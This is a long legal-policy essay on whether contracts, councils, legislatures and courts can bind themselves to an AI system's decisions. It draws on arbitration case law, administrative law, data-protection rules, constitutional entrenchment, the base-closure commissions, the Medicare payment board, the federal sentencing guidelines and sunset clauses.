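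English courts have long enforced some agreements to accept a third party's decision. In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a landlord and a tenant had agreed that a surveyor would fix the price for giving up a lease. The surveyor chose £10,000. The landlord then obtained much lower valuations, but the Court of Appeal held her to the first figure because she had agreed to accept it and nobody had acted dishonestly. The court enforced the agreement as an ordinary contract, since the surveyor was not an arbitrator. An AI system that prices a lease or measures a contractor's work might fit this model quite well.

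But the subcontractor would lose the near-automatic confirmation that courts give an award. In a contract claim, she would have to prove the agreement, and the contractor could raise the usual defences, such as unconscionable terms or mistake. He could also argue that the decision came from a different version of the system from the one they had named, so he had never promised to obey it. She might still win without a full trial, but she would have to pay a lawyer to enforce a process she had chosen to save money.

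If the contractor's assets were abroad, she would have to win a judgment at home and hope that the foreign court recognised it, because the New York Convention covers only arbitral awards.

The parties can avoid some of this by locking $18,000 in a self-executing contract beforehand. The contract then pays out according to the system's verdict, and if the contractor loses, he must sue to get the money back and faces the legal doubts that the winner would otherwise have faced.

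### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, nobody had agreed to an AI decision. Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when Osman had beds available but was not paid. Their agreement allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. The authority gave what it called its final refusal in November 2021, and Osman's association gave notice in August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

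The only authorities the arbitrator had cited for his own reasoning were a scholarly article, three court rulings and an arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the rulings and the award did not exist. The reference numbers he gave led to unrelated cases.

Justice Sheehan set the award aside in April 2026. He rejected an argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, because a legal error is not a ground for annulment. But he held that the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen, and that an arbitrator may not delegate it. His practical reason was that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it. He needed no expert evidence that AI was involved to conclude from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

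That inference is open to question. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the arbitrator later said that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted what it gave him. If so, he was careless about his citations but had not handed over the decision. The judge also found that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly, although the judgment cites a real appeal ruling that upheld a similar notice requirement. An arbitrator who had checked might have found that ruling and dismissed the claim anyway, but this was not certain, because another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

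The Quebec Superior Court did not ban arbitrators from using AI, and it left open cases in which the use was minimal or concerned a less important point. It also accepted that a decision might survive on appeal, where a court can consider whether the result was right. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground the judge used closely resembles one in the New York Convention, so courts elsewhere may find the ruling useful.

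The ruling's meaning is less clear for people who openly choose an AI system. The judge relied above all on the parties' right to the decider they had picked, and that right would support using an AI system if they had picked one. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* draws this conclusion and adds that such parties would have very little room to challenge the result. But the judge also worried that AI can't apply human values and that people would lose confidence in justice if a machine decided. Those concerns would remain even if both sides had consented.

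### Laws that require a human

Some legislatures have ruled out AI arbitrators. Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be natural persons, which excludes companies and machines. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure sets the same rule for domestic arbitration. Mayer Brown also relies on Article 1450 when discussing challenges to international awards, but Evans says the requirement doesn't cover those awards, which leaves more room for argument in cross-border cases. Evans also cites a 2025 survey of 11 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and India, that found none whose law clearly permits a robot arbitrator.

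California took a different approach in September 2026, with a law that forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law contains no exception for parties who consent. An earlier version also banned handing AI any task that could influence a decision (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the stricter version would make the association's AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state.

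The final text may still have that effect. It would be hard to argue that the AI Arbitrator's analysis and draft award play no part in deciding a case. The association would argue that the human arbitrator decides afresh at every stage. The law fits less well with the more extreme arrangement in which the parties name an AI system as their only decider. It forbids "an arbitrator" to delegate, and in that case no human arbitrator has delegated anything. California courts might then ask whether the system could be an arbitrator at all.

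Evans thinks the association's process is probably lawful outside California because a qualified arbitrator reviews each draft and can reject it. He would think otherwise if the arbitrator lacked the time or information to assess the draft, or felt pressure not to depart from it. A court would find this hard to check because the parties never see the draft.

### A council must keep listening

In England and other common-law countries, a public body may not "fetter" its discretion, which means deciding in advance how to use it and refusing to consider anything else. The body may adopt a policy if it remains willing to make exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because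 officials may apply a firm rule so long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say.

*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to the council's plan. The housing minister dismissed a company's planning appeal to dig gravel from farmland, under a policy of not releasing such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed his decision. He could give his colleague's view great weight, but Parliament had given him the decision, and he had in effect let his colleague make it.

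An English council that resolved to accept an AI system's verdict on every disputed permit would make the same mistake. It could lawfully adopt a policy of normally following the system, as long as somebody really considers whether the homeowner on Mill Lane has a good reason for an exception. The law therefore allows the third step on the scale of bindingness, a default that people can override, but not a final verdict.

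The rule is a problem for the argument from credibility because it gives the donor a right to explain why his extension is special. A judge can't easily take that right away without also taking it from the resident with the withdrawn flood map. The council could still make favours harder to grant by having officers hear requests for exceptions in public and publish their reasons.

A homeowner who relied on the council's promise might ask a court to enforce it. English courts sometimes enforce a clear official promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home where it had told severely disabled residents they could live for life. But courts will not normally do this if the authority had no power to make the promise, and the council had no power to make this one.

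The restriction applies to public powers more than to ordinary business. A council that hires a builder can agree to arbitrate disputes over the bill, as any customer can, and could probably agree to let an AI system measure the work. It couldn't use the same kind of contract to decide a planning application.

### Who may hold the power to decide

Even a council that keeps an open mind needs legal authority to hand over a decision. The Local Government Act 1972 lets English councils delegate most functions to committees, officers or other councils, and software is none of these. Parliament can supply that authority. Since 1998, British law has allowed a computer to make social security decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

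Without such a law, a court may rule that an automated output is not legally a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to offer to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office demanded the interest, and two of the three appeal judges agreed that it could, because no official had considered waiving it. The third judge objected that whether a decision exists should not depend on a human mental process when governments are automating more of their work. A homeowner who builds in reliance on an AI approval could be in the taxpayer's position if the council later disowned the approval.

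A general rule in Germany's administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where another law authorises them and the authority has no discretion. The rule suits a tax assessment but excludes Mill Lane, where the dispute is over how much lost daylight is too much.

In the United States, the answer depends partly on who controls whoever makes the decision. A 1985 statute required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, calculated the cuts, and the president had to order exactly those. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement 7–2. According to the main opinion, calculating the cuts took judgment and was therefore part of carrying out the law, which the Constitution leaves to the executive branch. Congress could remove the Comptroller General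 from office, so giving him that power in effect kept it for Congress.

The ruling did not forbid Congress to bind the president to a formula or to somebody else's calculation. It implies that if an AI system did the calculation, a court would consider who can retrain or replace the system. Congress could not give an AI system power over spending cuts while keeping the right to change the system through one of its own committees. Congress had anticipated trouble and included a fallback in the 1985 statute, under which the cuts would need an ordinary vote of Congress. A similar clause would be sensible in any promise to obey an AI.

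Letting a private company control a public decision raises a separate legal problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company's calculations for a telephone subsidy because the agency kept the final say. An agency that had to accept whatever a supplier's model produced would have a much weaker case. *Bowsher* does not bind cities, whose powers depend mainly on state law, but the federal guarantee of due process does. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let two-thirds of the property owners on a street decide how far back their neighbours had to build. The city had to set the line they requested, and the ordinance did not require their choice to be reasonable.

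### When a score counts as the decision

France allows public bodies to automate individual decisions completely, within limits that its Constitutional Council set in a June 2018 ruling. The public body must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. If the person asks it to reconsider, it can't rely solely on the algorithm again. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it has to keep secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without the public body's control and approval.

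The last condition matters for a commitment that lasts for years, because a French authority could not promise to obey a system that rewrites its own rules. A fixed version would meet the condition more easily, and so would an updated one that officials had tested and approved. A clause that automatically replaced the system with the supplier's next model would be doubtful, because nobody at the authority would have approved the new rules. The requirement for a detailed explanation may be harder to meet. A large language model can write reasons for refusing a third storey, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.

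Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals, but not companies, a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions if a law authorises the decision, if a contract makes it necessary, or if the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Two individuals could therefore consent to an AI verdict, but they could not easily consent to one that no human would ever reconsider.

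Under the *SCHUFA* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, an organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by calling the system's output advice. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the German court found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had decided, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the applicant could not learn from either why she had been refused.

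The judgment concerned credit scores, but its reasoning also fits planning officers who never depart from their system's advice. If the council nearly always refuses when the system does, a court could treat the system's output as the decision and require the safeguards that apply to decisions. This is the best legal answer so far to advice that binds in practice. The judgment leaves open how often people must depart from a system's advice before they no longer draw strongly on it.

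Lawmakers have been loosening these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to restate Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and to clarify that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and generally permits significant automated decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene. But the Act changes data protection law and leaves the rule against fettering in place, so it does not let an English council obey an AI on planning.

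### Judges who rely on AI

Courts are stricter about their own members. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which Justice Sheehan quoted, do not allow judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable. The EU's AI Act states in its preamble that humans must make the final decisions in court. In India, the Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 forbids judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments.

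In particular cases, courts have mostly ruled according to whether the judge had made up their own mind. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Evans discusses, Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing a man, on condition that the score did not determine the sentence. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's use of ChatGPT in 2024 because he had reached a reasoned decision before consulting it. In October 2025, an appeal court in Argentina annulled a criminal conviction after finding that the judge had left in a line of chatbot output stating that the text was ready to copy and paste.

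The question is harder when a judge relied on AI but got the law right. India's Supreme Court took up such a dispute in February 2026. A trial judge had cited judgments that an AI tool had made up, and the state's high court had let the order stand because it agreed with the legal principle. The Supreme Court observed that basing a decision on invented judgments would be misconduct, not just a mistake. This is close to Justice Sheehan's view and implies that accuracy is no defence. If so, a judge could not justify a promise to obey an AI by showing that it decides better than judges do.

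In Canadian immigration cases, applicants challenged refusals because officers had used Chinook, a government spreadsheet tool. The Federal Court dismissed the challenges because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision, and the government said that the tool only displayed information and contained no decision-making algorithm. A decision would be harder to defend if the officer had adopted a system's recommendation, and harder still if the council had ordered the officer to adopt it.

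### Which promises would hold

No court has yet ruled on most of these arrangements, so some of the answers below are predictions.

| Promise | Likely legal force |
|---|---|
| Two businesses accept an award that an AI drafts and a human arbitrator genuinely reviews | Enforceable as an award in most places; doubtful in California under the new law |
| Two businesses accept an AI's decision with no human arbitrator | Enforceable as a contract; unsettled as an award under the federal Act; not an award in French domestic arbitration |
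| A council will normally follow the AI but will consider exceptions | Lawful as a policy in England, but leaves the council free to depart from any verdict |
| A council will obey every verdict, with no statute behind it | Void in England and probably in many American cities |
| A statute lets an AI decide, with a right to human reconsideration | Generally valid in Europe if it meets conditions such as France's |
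| A judge will decide as the AI does | Void |

A legally void promise can still determine how a council decides applications. The homeowner on Mill Lane could ask a court to quash a refusal if the council had never really considered her application, but she would have to find out how the council had decided, pay a lawyer and start her case within weeks. If she won, the court would normally send the application back to the council rather than grant her the third storey. Most applicants would give up or redesign the building. A council could therefore follow an unlawful resolution for years until somebody with enough money at stake challenged it. It might then have to defend hundreds of earlier decisions made under that resolution.

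The council could avoid that risk by asking the legislature for authority, because most of the obstacles in public law come from statutes that assign decisions to particular people or bodies. The legislature could name the system, or the office that chooses it, and provide for a human to reconsider the system's verdicts. The homeowner's protection from a later change of mind would then depend on how easily the legislature could repeal that law.

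## What happens when a legislature makes a commitment hard to repeal?

A legislature can usually repeal a law by the same simple majority that passed it, so a statute ordering a council to obey an AI system would last only until a later majority objected. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change. Constitutions do this in several ways, though the ones that are hardest to amend don't seem to last longest. Three American statutes tried to give outsiders' recommendations or formulas the force of law. Congress let independent commissions close military bases in five rounds, but it abolished a Medicare board before the board had any members, and the Supreme Court made binding sentencing guidelines advisory.

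### Supermajorities, delays and forbidden amendments

To protect the council's AI scheme from repeal, a state legislature with 100 members could require 67 votes instead of 51, two votes several months apart, or a referendum. Elster's *Ulises revisitado* surveys the obstacles to amendment that constitutions use. In Sweden, two successive parliaments must pass an amendment. In Bulgaria, an amendment needs three-quarters of all members in three votes on three different days. If it gets between two-thirds and three-quarters, its supporters can try again two to five months later, when two-thirds is enough. Federal countries commonly require the consent of some of their states as well.

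Delays and supermajorities protect against different things. In a 100-member legislature, a two-thirds rule lets 34 members block a repeal indefinitely, while a one-year delay lets 51 members repeal the commitment if they still want to a year later. A delay therefore suits a legislature that fears a rash decision before an election. A supermajority is harder to justify because it also blocks a considered and lasting change of mind, like the one that Verbeek's eleven-year-old Mark can expect.

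The rule that makes repeal hard must also be hard to repeal. If the 67-vote rule is an ordinary law, 51 members can repeal it and then repeal the AI scheme the same day. Canada guards against this by requiring unanimous consent to change its amendment procedure.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further. A two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers can amend most of it, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule. Elster points out that Article 79 is not itself among the protected provisions, so on a literal reading the two chambers could delete the ban and then do what it had forbidden. Most German constitutional lawyers reject that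 reading. Even so, the commitment can be undone under Article 146, which says the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. His premise was that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it while they are alive but can't control it after they die. He used a French mortality table to work out how long a majority lasts, and found that half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and every constitution naturally expires after that time.

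Jefferson argued that giving laws an expiry date is better than relying on the living to repeal the ones they dislike. The people can't all assemble, their representatives are unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions take control of public bodies, so a law can survive long after most people have stopped wanting it. This applies even to an AI scheme that nobody has formally entrenched, because developers who do well under it can keep it just by preventing a vote on repeal.

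In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that whatever made a law hard to repeal would also make it hard to renew. If a renewal failed, the property rights that depended on the law would disappear, and people would fight over what should replace them. Land would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would work less steadily if they couldn't count on keeping the results. Madison added that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. The United States had borrowed to win its independence, and later generations would benefit from independence at least as much as the generation that fought for it.

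Madison concluded that people who live under an established law without objecting have tacitly agreed to it. This is a reasonable defence of laws that continue until repealed, but a weaker defence of entrenchment. Under a two-thirds rule, 60 of 100 members can openly object and still fail to repeal the law, so its survival doesn't show that they tacitly agree to it.

His argument about property also supports stable rules only for as long as people need them to plan. The homeowner on Mill Lane, who spends $8,000 on drawings, needs the rules to hold for perhaps a year. A developer building a new district may need ten years, but neither of them needs the council to bind itself forever.

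The case for entrenchment is stronger for rules that make collective decisions possible. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* argues that a people can't form a collective will until it has rules for making collective choices. Somebody has to settle who may vote and how to count the votes before there can be a majority. It makes sense to protect such rules from whoever won the last election. An AI system that decides building permits is different, because the council could decide permits before it had one.

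### Who is tying up whom?

Elster once cited independent central banks and regular elections as ways a society might bind itself, as Ulysses did. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* and the essays around it. He quotes his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is exaggerated, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

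One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In 1789, the king gathered troops around the constituent assembly and later ordered another regiment towards Paris. The assembly's constitution of 1791 barred him from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly was restraining the king, who had no part in the decision.

In another example, 51% of the people writing a constitution favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority. They vote to protect those rights and to require a 67% majority to change them. Unlike Ulysses, who gave up something he knew he would want, they have made it harder for their opponents to get what those opponents want.

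Elster (2006), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, adds that it is often unclear who the "self" in self-binding is. A convention that writes a constitution and then disbands no longer exists to be bound. A legislature that writes rules for future legislatures comes closer to binding itself, but only loosely. Elster does find some real cases of self-binding. In 1989–90, Hungary's parliament created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws, whereas Romania's assembly kept the power to overrule its court.

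Elster also doubts that a society can make its commitments binding. An individual can give her money to a bank that won't return it before Christmas, but a society has nobody outside itself, apart from a few international bodies, to hold it to its promises. *Parchment and Politics* calls this the "positive puzzle" of constitutionalism: why would a popular president obey a constitutional limit that stands in the way? Elster cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft France's 1848 constitution and thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a government permanent.

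An entrenched AI system could bind opponents in the same way. Suppose a council majority that favours tall buildings expects to lose the next election. It could write its preferences into the system's instructions, put the system in the city charter and describe the result as taking politics out of planning. After the election, the new majority couldn't change how the city decides permits. One way to expose this is to ask the old majority whether it would still entrench the system if its opponents wrote the instructions.

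### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long, however firmly their drafters tried to protect them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) uses historical data on constitutions around the world. The publisher's summary says that only half last more than nine years, while the University of Illinois's summary puts the figure at nineteen. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper from the same project, gives an average of 17 years since 1789, though a few very old constitutions can pull an average above the median. On any of these figures, at least half of all constitutions are gone by about the age at which Jefferson thought they should expire.

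Political and social crises are a large part of the reason, but design seems to matter too. The earlier paper found that constitutions last longer if many people take part in adopting them and if they are detailed and flexible. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that constitutions tend to survive longer when they have judicial review and a relatively low threshold for amendment. If people can't adjust a constitution, they eventually have to replace it. Norway still has its constitution of 1814, which it has amended hundreds of times. The United States has amended its own only 27 times, but its courts have reinterpreted it extensively.

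These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier both to keep a constitution and to amend it. A constitution can also outlive its usefulness, so a long life isn't always a success. Still, the pattern gives a legislature some reason to doubt that a very rigid commitment to an AI system would last very long. If the council can't correct how the system treats basements, residents who care about basements have to campaign against the whole system.

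### Closing military bases

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed military bases much as they liked. After large closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required lengthy studies before any major closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the law effectively stopped the Department of Defense from closing sizable bases. Members of Congress had strong reasons to defend the base in their own district and little reason to help close bases elsewhere.

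Congress agreed to a process for closing military bases before it had seen the list of closures. In the rounds of 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, the defence secretary proposed closures using published criteria, and an independent commission reviewed the list and could change it. The president could accept the commission's list or return it for further work. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. The first round, in 1988, also relied on an independent commission and an all-or-nothing vote.

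The all-or-nothing vote matters most. Suppose the list covers bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. If Congress could remove single bases, those 30 members could each trade a vote on another subject for help saving a base, and the list would soon shrink. If Congress can only reject the whole list, the 30 need about 190 colleagues to give up the savings to protect bases outside their own districts.

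Resolutions to reject the recommended base closures never came close to passing. *“Fast Track” Congressional Consideration of Recommendations of the Base Realignment and Closure* (Davis, 2005) lists House votes of 43–381 in 1989, 60–364 in 1991 and 75–343 in 1995, and a Senate vote of 12–83 in 1993. The House rejected another resolution in 2005, by 85–324.

Rejecting the list was harder than winning a simple majority in Congress. A president who had just approved the list would probably veto a resolution against it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) also shows that the procedure for rejecting the list could be changed. The statute let any member call for a vote on rejection, but the Constitution allows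 each chamber to change its own procedures. In September 2005, the House limited that right to the majority leader or somebody the leader chose. This weakened the safeguard, because one person could then decide whether the House voted. Opponents could not rely on the courts either. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review the decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard.

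The commission could separately correct a mistake about a single base. It heard from the affected communities and could remove a base before the list became final. In 2005 it kept open two bases the Pentagon had wanted to close, the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine and the submarine base at New London, Connecticut.

The commissions recommended closing or reorganising more than 100 facilities, and the Department of Defense puts the savings from all five rounds at $12 billion a year, though its estimates have been unreliable. The one-time cost of the 2005 round rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because the original plan had left out some construction, and government auditors found that the department had overvalued the savings by as much as 67%. A senior defence official later acknowledged that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee costs and that the department had deliberately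 used the round to pay for new facilities. A binding package therefore protected expensive additions from scrutiny as well as good closures from political bargaining.

The legal authority for base-closure rounds expired in April 2006, so the arrangement ended without Congress having to repeal anything. Each year from 2013 to 2017, the Defense Department asked for a new round, and Congress refused. Reversing an individual closure was much harder once the troops had left and the land had gone to a local developer.

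### The Medicare board that never sat

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The president was to nominate its 15 members and the Senate to confirm them. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare the projected growth in spending per person with a target. If projected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. If the board produced no proposal, the secretary had to write one. The law forbade proposals that would ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so the savings had to come mainly from cutting what Medicare paid insurers, drug companies and providers. It also barred courts from reviewing how the secretary carried out a proposal.

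The law gave Congress one narrow way to shut the process down. A member had to introduce a resolution, in wording the law prescribed, by 1 February 2017. Three-fifths of all members of each chamber then had to pass it, and it had to become law by 15 August. Diane Cohen and Michael Cannon argued in a 2012 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that if Congress missed this window, the law would leave it no way to get rid of the board.

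Congress missed the window but abolished the board anyway in February 2018, through an ordinary budget law that passed the House 240–186. The special procedure would have required 261 votes in a full House. The repeal was valid because one Congress can't use a statute to stop a later Congress from passing another, so the deadline and the three-fifths rule could make repeal harder but couldn't prevent it.

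By then the board had existed for almost eight years without any members. No president had nominated anyone, and spending had never grown fast enough to require a proposal, so the board's history doesn't show whether binding recommendations would have controlled costs. The board also had few defenders. Doctors, hospitals and drug companies had lobbied against it, and an earlier repeal bill had passed the House by 307 to 111. Nobody had built a business around its decisions or stood to lose money from its repeal. An AI permit system would gain such defenders within a few years, as owners and developers bought land in expectation of its verdicts, and they might protect it better than a three-fifths rule could.

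### Sentencing by table

Until 1987, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to the legal maximum, and people who had committed similar crimes received very different sentences. Congress had created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to reduce these differences. The commission's guidelines use a table with 43 levels of offence and six categories of criminal history, and a judge finds the defendant's place in it to get a range in months. Under the 1984 statute, the judge had to sentence within that range unless the case had an important feature that the commission hadn't adequately considered. Of the three statutes, this one most resembles an AI's verdict, because it applied a formula to individual people.

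The guidelines apparently made judges' sentences more alike. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, compared judges in the same courthouses. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in their early years.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission could revise the federal sentencing guidelines, and its amendments took effect after about six months unless Congress passed a law to stop them. The guidelines treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. In 1995 the commission tried to make them treat the two drugs alike, but Congress blocked the change. Congress did not reduce the ratio until 2010, when it lowered it to about 18 to 1. Giving elected politicians a veto over changes to a formula can therefore preserve an error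 that the formula's writers want to fix.

The sentencing guidelines stopped being binding because of a case that nobody had brought to reform the system. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack with intent to sell it. On those facts, the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range, and the judge gave him 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a judge had found facts that increased the sentence the law allowed. As the remedy, a different majority struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, so judges still had to consult them but could depart from them.

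Disparities between judges then doubled, according to Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), which used data on more than 600,000 defendants. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average could expect about three extra months in prison before *Booker*, and about six after *Booker* and the rulings that followed it. Judges appointed after 2005 followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. If that holds for other kinds of advice, a formerly binding system would lose influence as the people who once had to obey it retired.

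The guidelines still had a strong effect as advice. About half of sentences fell within the recommended range a decade after the ruling, compared with about 70% just before it. Greater disparity between judges doesn't mean sentences became less just overall. In 2007, the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could reject the crack ratio because they disagreed with it. Only some did, which increased disparity but also corrected some sentences. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach found in a 2012 study that judges' discretion did not add to racial disparities and may have reduced them.

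Unlike arbitration, the guidelines had a way to reopen a whole class of cases. When the commission lowers a range, it can apply the change to people already in prison. It did this for most drug offences in 2014, and judges then shortened about 30,000 sentences by an average of roughly two years. A council that found its system had undervalued daylight would need a similar power.

### Entrenching an AI's authority

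A legislature can read a rule before entrenching it, but if it entrenches an AI system's authority, it binds later majorities to thousands of verdicts that nobody has seen. Congress hadn't seen the base-closure lists in advance either, but it knew the criteria, and each commission produced one list and then closed. An entrenched AI permit system would keep deciding cases about buildings and needs that the people who set it up never considered.

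A commitment that is hard to repeal may bind people who never agreed to it. Suppose the council has 11 members and votes 6–5 to put the system in the city charter, with a two-thirds vote needed to remove it. Removal now takes eight votes, so four councillors can keep the system in place. If its opponents win seven seats at the next election, they will still have to obey it, even though their majority is larger than the one that adopted it. Elster notes the same imbalance in constitutions, which framers usually adopt by simple majority even when they require more for amendments. The council could avoid the imbalance by also requiring eight votes to entrench the system.

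A higher threshold would still leave out people who had no vote, such as children and residents who move to the city later. Unlike the subcontractor who goes to arbitration, the neighbour on Mill Lane has applied for nothing and signed nothing, yet the verdict may darken her kitchen. Defendants and base towns were in the same position, but they had some protection because they could put their case to a judge or a commission before the decision became final.

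The council could copy that arrangement if state law allowed it. The system would issue its verdicts in monthly lists of about 17. An independent panel would hear objections for four weeks and could correct individual verdicts. The council could then reject the whole list but not part of it. The resident on Weir Street could take her withdrawn flood map to the panel. The donor could do the same with his extension, but he would gain little from lobbying councillors, who could help him only by rejecting about 16 other verdicts too. The panel would then become the obvious target for pressure, so it would matter a lot who appointed it.

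None of this requires entrenching the system. The base-closure procedure worked through ordinary statutes, each covering a limited number of rounds. If the council wants to put something in the charter, a resident's right to have a person rehear her case is a better candidate than the choice of system, which can be left to an ordinary vote. Article 79(3) similarly protects the principle of democracy while leaving most policies to whoever wins the next election.

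## Do sunset clauses keep a commitment open to revision?

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, whereas a rule without one usually continues until somebody repeals it. Suppose the council's 11 members split 5–5 over the AI permit system and one abstains. A motion to repeal the system would fail, so it would keep deciding permits if the resolution had no end date. But if the resolution expired in March, the system would stop then, because a motion to renew it would fail too.

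Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that the difference is large because passing any law takes so much work. Repealing a permanent federal law normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president, so any one of them can block repeal. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the first Congress, when members debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Madison proposed the expiry date and won. Soon afterwards, he argued against Jefferson's plan for every law to expire.

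Alexander Hamilton made an early argument that expiry leads to review. The US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for at most two years at a time. Hamilton expected this limit to make members debate regularly whether the country needed an army, and to give their opponents regular chances to alert the public. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers will know more at the renewal than they did at the start. But he notes that lawmakers may pass a temporary law more readily and examine it less closely the next time. Kysar (2011), however, argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

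An expiry date alone produces no information about how well a rule works. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, therefore studies sunset clauses together with experimental legislation, which tries out a rule for a limited time and often on a limited group. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) borrows methods from field experiments to make such trials more objective. For two years, the council could send a random half of its disputed permits to the AI system and the other half to its officers, then have outside planners grade both. Even with 200 cases in each half, a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% would be hard to tell from chance. Some homeowners would also object to having their cases assigned at random.

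### Twelve years at a time in Texas

There is little evidence on how temporary laws work in practice, as Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov points out in an abstract on Election Law Blog. Texas has one of the longest records. Since 1977, its law has set a date for abolishing most state agencies unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff investigate and publish their own report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on recommendations before the legislature decides. If the legislature does not continue an agency, the agency can keep working for up to a year while it winds down.

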